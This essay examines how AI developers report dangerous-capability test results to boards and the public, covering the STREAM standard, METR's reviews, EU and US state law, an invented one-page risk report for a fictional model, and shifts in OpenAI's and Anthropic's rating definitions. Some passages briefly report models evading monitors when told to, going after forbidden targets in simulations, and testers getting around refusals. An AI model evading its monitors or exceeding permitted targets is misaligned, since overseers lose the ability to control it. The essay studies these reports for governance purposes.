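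Researchers could test the combination on AI results cheaply. They could describe the same model to all participants, telling some that it was "below threshold" and giving the rest a table with a probability, a range and a quality label. Each participant would then decide whether to buy a safeguard that was worth its price only if the probability was above 2 per cent. If the stated probability was 10 per cent, buying it would be the right answer, so the researchers could count mistakes instead of asking people how well informed they felt.

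A study with about 100 people per group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Brick and colleagues found for comprehension. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 400 per group. Few people oversee AI companies, so civil servants, journalists and directors from other industries could stand in for them.

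## Writing the report behind a rating, with a one-page specimen

A clear table helps a director only if the developer publishes the figures that belong in it. Researchers have proposed several standards for what a report on AI tests should contain, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have begun to set their own requirements. None of these would give a board everything it needs on one page, but together they already cover most of what that page should contain.

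### What developers report under STREAM

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, comes mainly from researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

| Group | Examples of what the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model; the scores that would show the capability to be present or absent; a sample question and answer |
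| Construction and grading | The number of questions; who wrote the marking scheme; how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; the safeguards that were active; prompts, tools and token limits |
| Performance | Average or best score; an interval; the number of runs; results under other settings |
| Baseline | How well human experts did, who they were and how much time they had |
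| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have overturned it; likely progress over the next three to six months; how long staff had to consider the results; who disagreed |

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues hold that outsiders cannot properly scrutinise a report unless it fully meets every criterion that applies.

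Answers to the questions about interpretation would add the most to a rating given on its own. In an invented example that accompanies the standard, three of a company's eight safety staff object to its rating, and the report gives their reasons. One objector thinks users will soon get more out of the model than the company has forecast. Someone who saw only the rating would not know that anyone had objected.

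The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion and still describe a badly designed test. It also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and not uplift studies or open-ended attempts by experts to misuse a model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks make up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's, so the standard would not apply to more than half of Anthropic's.

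### How three published reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores describe ordinary practice rather than compliance. The scorers had all helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored independently before the group settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object.

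The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19.

A report that matched the best of the three companies on each criterion would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them in full. None of the reports met the other seven, even partly. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or an account of what results would have proved its conclusion wrong.

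Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggested that the newer model was no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a version where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran the harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

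Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

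### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) review 68 papers on the failings of evaluation reports and then propose a short card that summarises all the tests of a general-purpose model. For each benchmark, the card gives the score, the scoring rule and the type of prompt. It also has rows for risk assessments by outsiders, with the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link. A developer would also publish a procedure for challenging its claims, with deadlines for its replies.

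The researchers filled in sample cards using information that developers had published. The card for a version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a safety score of 80.6 but no scoring rule and no outside assessment. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has no safety results.

A developer that announced only "Low" would have to publish that rating beside a nearly empty card. But "N.A." could mean either that nobody ran the test or that nobody published the result. The sample cards also have no column for intervals or for the score at which a capability would become dangerous.

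Evaluation Cards is a separate project with a similar name. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretive layer", software that gathers results others have published and helps people read them. For each result, it shows whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it can be compared with other scores. It gives researchers and policymakers different views of the same record.

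The tool covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5 per cent of cases. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent limit about half the time.

Where a report gave only a verdict, the tool would have shown that the developer was the only source for the result and that the settings were missing. It cannot supply details that a developer never published. This seriously limits its use for dangerous-capability evaluations, many of which are private.

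There is little sign that developers have adopted any of these formats. Reuel and colleagues note that most proposals for reporting have not been put into practice, and that forms developers must fill in by hand have seldom been widely used. Their own tool needs less cooperation from developers because it draws on existing records. STREAM needs more because only the developer can answer most of its questions.

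### How METR divides up a verdict

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports do not give one overall grade. For each main claim, METR judges the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether it agrees. This is how it assessed three claims in the February 2026 report on automated research:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
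| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

These labels also form a categorical scale and lose information in the same way as the developers' ratings. "Significant" covers a wide range of issues, since it applies to any that create meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leave the report's key conclusion standing. But METR defines the labels by how an issue affects its assessment of the report. An issue is "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion, so readers know what the word means even if they cannot tell how close an issue came to that threshold.

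Splitting the verdict helps because each kind of failure calls for a different response. If the reasoning is weak, a board can ask for a better argument. If information is missing, the board can ask for it. If the reviewer thinks the conclusion is false, the board may need to stop a release. A single grade of "agree" for the February report would have hidden the weak step in the middle row.

The label "Sufficient" could mislead a hurried reader, and "Clearly presented" would have been safer. METR calls information adequate if the developer has explained its evidence clearly and could not easily have resolved any ambiguity by sharing more. It therefore marked the information in one report "Sufficient" even though it considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion.

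The layout also gives the developer a list of things to fix. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. In one of the remaining issues, METR asked Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that Anthropic's conclusion would change if they were wrong.

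### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model with systemic risk (broadly, the risk of large-scale harm) on the market. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable, what safety margin the developer has allowed and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. It must also describe the tests, how staff scored them and elicited the model's abilities, and how the results compare with human performance where this makes sense. Developers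 include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which would fix one of the omissions Reed and colleagues found in all three reports. For its most capable models, a developer updates the report at least every six months.

Most of this goes to officials, not the public. Developers have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

American state law gives the public more direct access to reports, but those reports contain much less. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which is intended "to create more transparency", requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses, the kinds of output it produces and any restrictions on its use before deploying it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the report must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside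 evaluators. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that developers with revenue below $500 million can publish a less demanding report.

According to the same analysis, a company that uses a model only internally sends a summary of its assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the summary confidential. The law therefore gives the public no right to see an assessment of a model such as Anthropic's Model 2 while the company uses it only internally.

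The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires much the same report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that a developer can comply by putting the information in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must justify the redactions and keep records.

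Neither state's list mentions the number of attempts, an interval, the elicitation used or the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. A large developer could probably comply by summarising its assessment in a paragraph and giving the result as "below threshold". The European code calls for far more, but the reports written under it go to officials who can already demand further evidence.

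METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could cover the European and Californian rules in one document, with separate sections on what a model report contains and when to update it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with publishing fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

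### A one-page report for a board

The page below reports on an invented model called Kestrel. Its developer has tested whether the model can break into company networks, and the developer's board has to decide whether to pay for identity checks on customers who use it for security work.

| Kestrel | 12% chance that it can take over company networks (range 4% to 30%) |
|---|---|
| **Decision for the board** | Release Kestrel on 1 February 2027 with or without identity checks. The checks cost $4 million over six months. If the model has crossed the threshold, they should avert $80 million of damage, so they are worth buying if the chance of that is above 5%. Management recommends them. |
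| **Threshold** | Kestrel takes control of a typical company network in at least 20% of attempts, with the tools and money of a well-funded criminal group. |
| **Result** | 2 successes in 40 attempts, each on a different simulated network: 5% (95% interval: 1% to 17%). |
| **Elicitation tried** | Refusals removed; our best harness; 20 million tokens per attempt. |
| **Not tried** | Larger token budgets; extra training in hacking; networks with active defenders, which would be harder to attack. |
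| **Chance that the threshold is crossed** | 12%, down from 25% before testing. |
| **Confidence in that figure** | Low. We assume that our tests would detect the capability 60% of the time, which nobody has checked. Other reasonable assumptions give 4% to 30%. |
| **Strongest contrary evidence** | In 9 of the 38 failed attempts, Kestrel had reached the last step when it ran out of tokens. |
| **Who disagrees** | Two of seven reviewers. Our head of network security says 4%, because real companies have staff who respond to alarms. Our outside tester says 30%, because the token limit may explain the nine near misses. |
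| **What would change the verdict** | We are repeating the nine near misses with 100 million tokens each and will have the results on 15 February. Two or more successes would raise the chance to about 49%. Fewer would lower it to about 4%. |
| **Expires** | 1 August 2027, or as soon as we train Kestrel further or give customers larger token budgets. |

This developer rates a model "Low" if the whole 95% interval is below the threshold. The interval for Kestrel ends at 17 per cent and the threshold is 20, so the same result as a one-word rating would be:

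| Model | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Kestrel | Low |

The rating follows the company's rule correctly, but the interval accounts only for chance variation. The estimate of 12 per cent also allows for the possibility that a criminal group could get more out of the model than the testers did. That estimate is calculated with Bayes' rule from the starting estimate of 25 per cent, the detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

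At 12 per cent, the expected loss from releasing Kestrel without the checks is $9.6 million, while the checks cost $4 million. On these figures, a director who skipped the checks because the rating was "Low" would leave the company and its customers $5.6 million worse off on average.

The loss from a wrong decision about the checks depends on which dissenting reviewer is right. If the head of network security is right, the expected damage is $3.2 million, and buying the checks wastes $0.8 million. If the outside tester is right, the expected damage is $24 million, and going without the checks loses $20 million. A director who cannot tell which of them is right therefore has good reason to buy the checks.

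The board can also use the page to decide whether to wait for the repeated tests. Suppose these would produce at least two successes 70 per cent of the time if Kestrel had crossed the threshold, and 10 per cent of the time if it had not. The chance of at least two successes is then about 17 per cent, and in that case the board would buy the checks for $4 million. Otherwise it would release the model without them, with an expected loss of about $3.5 million. Waiting would therefore cost about $3.6 million on average, before counting the cost of delay. That is only $0.4 million less than buying the checks now, and even a short delay could cost more than this saving. It is better to release Kestrel on time with the checks and reconsider them on 15 February.

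Each row has a purpose, and leaving one out would usually make the result look better. Without the row on untried elicitation, the 60 per cent detection rate would seem arbitrary. If Kestrel had failed all 40 attempts, the result row would give the upper bound on its success rate instead of an interval. Without the expiry date, a board may rely on a rating long after the model, or the tools around it, have improved.

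### Hazardous detail and redaction

Some facts that help a board would also help an attacker. The row on near misses suggests that a larger token budget might be enough to break into a network. The directors can read that row in confidence, but the company might reasonably shorten it in the public version.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. It can also redact part of an item. In one of the standard's examples, a question about modifying a pathogen appears without the pathogen's name or the steps of the answer. The reader can still see the type of task, the approximate length of the hidden protocol (600 words) and the question's difficulty (average).

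Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in its 2025 sabotage report. METR looked at their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the redacted text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The last check is the most useful to outsiders, who otherwise cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR found the redactions reasonable.

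Outside checking of this kind works less well when redactions remove most of the important evidence, as they did in METR's November 2026 review. Readers then have to trust the reviewer almost as much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

### Length

If Anthropic's 186-page August report opened with a page like the specimen, a director could read that page in a few minutes and use the rest of the report to check particular points. Checking would be easier if each row gave the page number of its evidence. A report on four threat models would need four such pages.

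The extra work for staff should be modest if they have done the tests properly. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their standard, STREAM, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A developer fills in one part of their template once and another part for each test. The hard part of the Kestrel page is estimating the detection rate and the chance that remains after testing, which STREAM's criteria do not cover.

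A single page has to leave things out. The Kestrel page does not explain how staff built the simulated networks or how well human hackers do on them. A board that read only that page would miss a problem with either.

### Readers who see only the headline

Many people will read one line at most, so the page's title states its main finding. A journalist who copies the title will at least convey a probability and a range, which the word "Low" would not.

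The press can still misreport the number. A headline such as "12 per cent chance of AI cyber catastrophe" would present an estimate of what Kestrel can do as a forecast of what will happen. Naming the capability in the title makes this mistake less likely, but the company cannot prevent it.

Publishing a number may also put a company at a disadvantage. Kestrel would look more dangerous than a rival's model rated "Low", even if the rival's staff privately put the chance at 40 per cent. This gives every developer a reason to keep using words until the others stop. Legally requiring all large developers to report the probability would remove that disadvantage, and California and New York could add this to the duties they already impose.

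### Numbers chosen to reassure

The weakest figures on the page are the starting estimate of 25 per cent and the detection rate of 60 per cent, because both are judgements. If the company had used 10 and 80 per cent instead, the calculated chance that Kestrel had crossed the threshold would have been about 2 per cent, and the checks would no longer have seemed worth buying. A company that wanted to avoid the expense could probably persuade itself that those figures were right.

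Companies in other industries have published exact measurements that misled the public. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for about five years.

A developer can make this harder for itself by recording its assumptions before the test. In another of STREAM's examples, a company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance which results would raise its rating. It lists five conditions, including a success rate of at least 40 per cent for testers trying to get past the safeguards, and commits to a higher rating if the model meets any three. The Kestrel team could likewise have submitted its figures of 25 and 60 per cent in advance. It could also have checked the detection rate by running the tests, with the usual set-up, on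 older models whose hacking ability is now well known.

If a company privately decided that 12 per cent counts as "Low", it could reassure a board just as easily, but the outside tester would have no stated assumption to dispute.

SB 53 offers some deterrence by prohibiting false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But according to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a quarter of what Kestrel's identity checks would cost. It would also be hard to prove that a company had chosen "Low" in bad faith, because the word has no fixed meaning. If the company had filed a detection rate of 60 per cent before the test and then published 80 per cent, investigators could compare the two documents.

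## Comparing ratings across years and companies

Even developers that define their rating words sometimes revise the definitions. A director who compares this year's rating with last year's, or one company's with another's, may be comparing two different scales. A rating may change because the model, the evidence, the safeguards or the definition changed. Any of these can also change while the rating stays the same.

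### OpenAI drops two levels and a category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced the company's first rating scale, which had four levels and which it later used for o3-mini. Every model would get two grades in each area. For the first, staff would test a version without safeguards, adapted to bring out the dangerous ability. For the second, they would run the same tests on a version with safeguards.

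OpenAI (2023) allowed a model to be released only if it was rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and to be developed further only if that rating was High or below. A model rated Critical without safeguards could therefore, in principle, be released if safeguards lowered its rating two levels, to Medium.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium risk ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its safety work. The company could release a model with either rating, so no rule depended on the difference between them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi replies that the lower levels still helped people think about how capable different models were. He had used the old scale to rate GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical. The new scale doesn't show when a model improves from harmless to almost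 High, because both levels count as "not High".

OpenAI also stopped rating persuasion. It argued that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a response from society as a whole. It said it would address them through its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. thezvi objects that the old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and that people might never undo the harm because the model could persuade them not to try. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, supports the removal but raises some concern about manipulation and deception.

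thezvi's objection is strongest for the top of the old scale. o3-mini had been only Medium, about as persuasive as typical human writing. But a company that no longer rates persuasion has no scale on which to notice a model approaching the top. In May 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its second framework, the one for legal purposes.

The word "critical" could confuse readers even here. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) ran in Fortune under a headline stating that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". A reader who knew the scale might have thought that OpenAI had lowered a Critical rating, when it had stopped rating persuasion.

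OpenAI also stopped grading models with their safeguards in place. It now rates what a model can do without safeguards, then judges separately whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the old method deeply confused. A model with safeguards refuses most dangerous requests in a test and so gets a reassuring grade, even though determined users can get around the refusals. The new method is sounder, but it drops the old rule's clear limit, and the same commentary complains that "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

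OpenAI published a list of its changes to the Preparedness Framework, but thezvi warns that the list is incomplete. Comparing the 2023 and 2025 versions directly is safer. In 2023 OpenAI promised independent third-party audits of its evaluations, but in 2025 it promised outside evaluation only when it thought a release warranted this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that the company had ignored the earlier promise, and describes the new one as weaker but more honest.

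### What "Critical" required in each version

The definition of Critical for cybersecurity depends partly on zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI grades | Risk, once without safeguards and once with them | Capability without safeguards |
| First way to reach Critical | The model finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in all software projects, without human help | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
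| Second way to reach Critical | The model plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal | The same |
| Condition for further development | Safeguards bring the grade down to High | OpenAI halts until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Condition for release | Safeguards bring the grade down to Medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

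thezvi considered the new cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged. But "many" systems is a lower bar than "all", and the difference matters for a model that can break into some of the best-defended software in the world but not everything.

The 2025 version was stricter about development on paper, because it required OpenAI to stop development until it had written a standard. Its rule for release was harder to check than the 2023 version's. The 2023 version defined Medium for each area, so outsiders could at least ask whether a model with safeguards was Medium.

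### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it rated the model Critical (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions.

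The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, or zero-days. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it took control of both.

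Two hardened systems may not count as "many", so the rating also depended on OpenAI's judgement that Astra could do the same elsewhere. Under the 2023 definition, the published evidence would not have shown that Astra could break "all" software, but it would clearly have supported a High rating, which required exploits against hardened targets without human help. Unless Astra also met the second condition, the same test results could have led to a rating of High in 2023 and Critical in 2025.

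OpenAI's 2023 release rule applied to a model's grade with safeguards, while Astra's Critical rating describes the model without them. The rating alone therefore doesn't show that selling Astra would have broken the old rule. To release Astra under that rule, OpenAI would have had to show that the version with safeguards was at most Medium, roughly a tool that saves skilled attackers time but cannot break into hardened systems by itself.

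OpenAI gave no such grade, but it published some of the evidence that would have gone into one. In tests of attempts to get around cyber refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, which weakens the case for release because the monitors are one of the main safeguards. A reader cannot tell from "sufficiently minimize" how OpenAI weighed these findings against each other.

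The remaining risk also depends on who uses the model. The testers with access to the advanced functions have a more dangerous product than the public does, but the model has the same rating for both. The 2023 version already mentioned restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so this part of OpenAI's plan fits both versions.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to pose a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's "critical" rating was for Astra's capability, and the company judged in the same announcement that safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI had rated only its own models, so the announcement did not show that Astra was the first in the industry to reach this level.

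It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its rule on development. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had not yet made the update on 18 August, when it already thought Astra might be Critical. It had paused some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

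OpenAI followed its rule if those requirements count as the missing Critical standard; otherwise, it should have halted development. Its posts describe the new safeguards in detail but do not specify how much protection a Critical model needs, so outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023, so readers could also have checked the wrong version. The December 2023 version contains the old definition of Critical and the old condition for release.

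### When the tests change but the label does not

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution, but not Critical, the same rating it gave earlier models in the GPT-5 series. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company had retired two of its three tests for Critical and added three new ones. The pass marks for the new tests are provisional, and OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

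A reader who knew only that both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were "not Critical" could not tell whether Astra was closer to the threshold. For three of the four current tests, OpenAI solved this problem by reporting GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as well:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
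| Predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra was slightly better on two tests and no better on the third, so on this evidence it had moved only a little closer to Critical.

Comparing scores over time also requires counting refusals the same way each time. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the pass mark of 80. It had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some High-level tests, so someone who compared only raw scores could mistake better safety training for weaker knowledge.

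### Anthropic's reworded thresholds

Anthropic judged in both February and August 2026 that its models had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but it changed the threshold between the two judgments. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give dangerous groups significant help, so under the old wording it might have had to report that its models had crossed the threshold.

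There is a good argument that the new wording is clearer. "Significantly help" is vague, since a specialist can get significant help from an ordinary database. It is easier to judge whether a team would still need to recruit a leading expert. But a company that raises a threshold just as its models approach it will look as if it is avoiding the consequences. Anthropic could have addressed this suspicion by giving the August verdict under both definitions, so that readers could separate the effect of the new wording from any change in the models.

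Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research, from replacing a junior researcher to doubling the pace of research. Neither threshold is clearly higher, because AI might meet either one without meeting the other. Readers therefore can't tell from the two ratings alone whether Anthropic's models came closer to automating research.

### A verdict corrected six months later

In its August report, Anthropic also changed a rating it had already published. In February it had rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low", relying on filters that block dangerous answers. It later found that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had used the platforms, in around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the records of what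 they would have caught.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

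The check was least thorough for red-teaming, although Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got access by being hired for that work. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 flagged transcripts and found no real misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse (the 95% upper bound). The check would also have missed any misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said the discovery made other unknown gaps seem more likely. It now rates the February risk "low". ai.rud.is calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". A trustee who had relied on the February rating would have needed to read the August report to learn that Anthropic had revised it. Even so, Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, since few outsiders could have discovered the gap.

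### Finding the cause of a change

These cases have different causes:

| Case | What changed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rated o3-mini for persuasion but not o3 | Definition |
| GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity and Astra was Critical | Model |
| OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, then rated it Critical | Evidence |
| OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release, then judged it safe to release | Safeguards |
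| Anthropic replaced its test for automated research | Definition |
| Anthropic's models stayed below the threshold for novel weapons | Definition |
| Anthropic corrected its February rating for non-novel weapons | Evidence |
| Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" | The company's uncertainty, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |

The correction for non-novel weapons reflects a change in what Anthropic knew, not a change in its safeguards. The filters were already off in February, but the company learned this only later. It closed the gap in April, which should have lowered the risk, so the corrected rating went up after the actual risk had probably gone down.

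Misjudging why a rating changed can lead to the wrong response. If a model has become more capable, a board may need to fund stronger safeguards. If the company has discovered a gap in its safeguards, the board should first ask what else nobody has checked. If only the definition of the rating has changed, the risk may be the same.

### The same capability at two companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a level for models that could help someone without expert training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The definitions are similar enough to invite comparison:

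| | OpenAI's High, 2023 | OpenAI's High, 2025 | Anthropic's CB-1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| How much it helps | "Meaningfully improved assistance" | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Significant help |
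| What they can do with it | Create a CBRN threat | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it |
| Help for experts with novel threats | Also counts as High | Counts only at the Critical level | Has its own threshold, CB-2 |

Anthropic's definition is stricter than OpenAI's because it requires that the weapon have catastrophic potential and that the attacker be able to deploy it. OpenAI could rate a model High for helping a science graduate make a small amount of a known poison, even if the model didn't reach Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI's definition also changed between 2023 and 2025. A model that could help only experts, and only with a fairly weak novel threat, would have been High under the first version but not the second.

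None of the definitions gives the proportion of people the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks whether High means enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000.

The companies' definitions for automated research differ more. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is a fivefold increase over the 2024 pace of research, sustained for several months. A company whose research had doubled in speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of that test. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which thezvi guesses would speed up work by 50 to 100 per cent. He adds that if the baseline were 2021 instead of 2024, OpenAI would already have been close to High in April 2025.

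Ratings can't be compared when one company doesn't rate a risk that others do. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic dropped its category for cyber operations in February 2026, although OpenAI and Google both treat this as a core test. Anthropic's policy therefore has no cyber threshold for Claude to cross, but someone who saw a Critical rating for Astra and no cyber rating for Claude might conclude that Claude was safer.

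Google DeepMind has also changed its definitions. It narrowed its critical levels to the threats that most needed strict governance (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added the lower tracked levels. "Below the critical level" may therefore mean something different for a Gemini model from early 2025 than for one from late 2026.

### Four checks on any rating

Before acting on a rating, a decision-maker can ask for the definition and its date, what has changed since the last rating, what the developer tested, and what action follows. Two of the ratings above would give these answers:

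| Check | OpenAI on Astra's cyber capability | Anthropic on non-novel weapons, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and date | Critical, as defined in April 2025; rated on 1 September 2026 | "Very low", with no stated range; corrected to "low" in August |
| What changed | The evidence, since "cannot rule out" on 7 August | The evidence about the filters |
| What the developer tested | Known and recent software flaws, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, without the public version's cyber limits | The assessment left out the contractor platforms |
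| What action follows | Safeguards during development and before release; limited access to the strongest functions | No set action; executives weigh the risk against the benefits |

The date should be given with the version of the report. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists six sets of changes in September alone, including corrected scores and a longer account of the limits of its alignment tests. A director who had only the card from the day of release would have missed all of them.

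The answer about what action follows from a rating should cover the particular model, because the same rating can lead to different actions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model was also rated Critical, so a director who knew only its rating could not have predicted that OpenAI would hold it back.

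If the definition or the tests have changed, the director can ask the developer to rate the new model by the old definition and to run the old model on the new tests. OpenAI made the second comparison for Astra in biology. Rating a model by an old definition may need no new experiments, because the company can reassess the evidence it already has.
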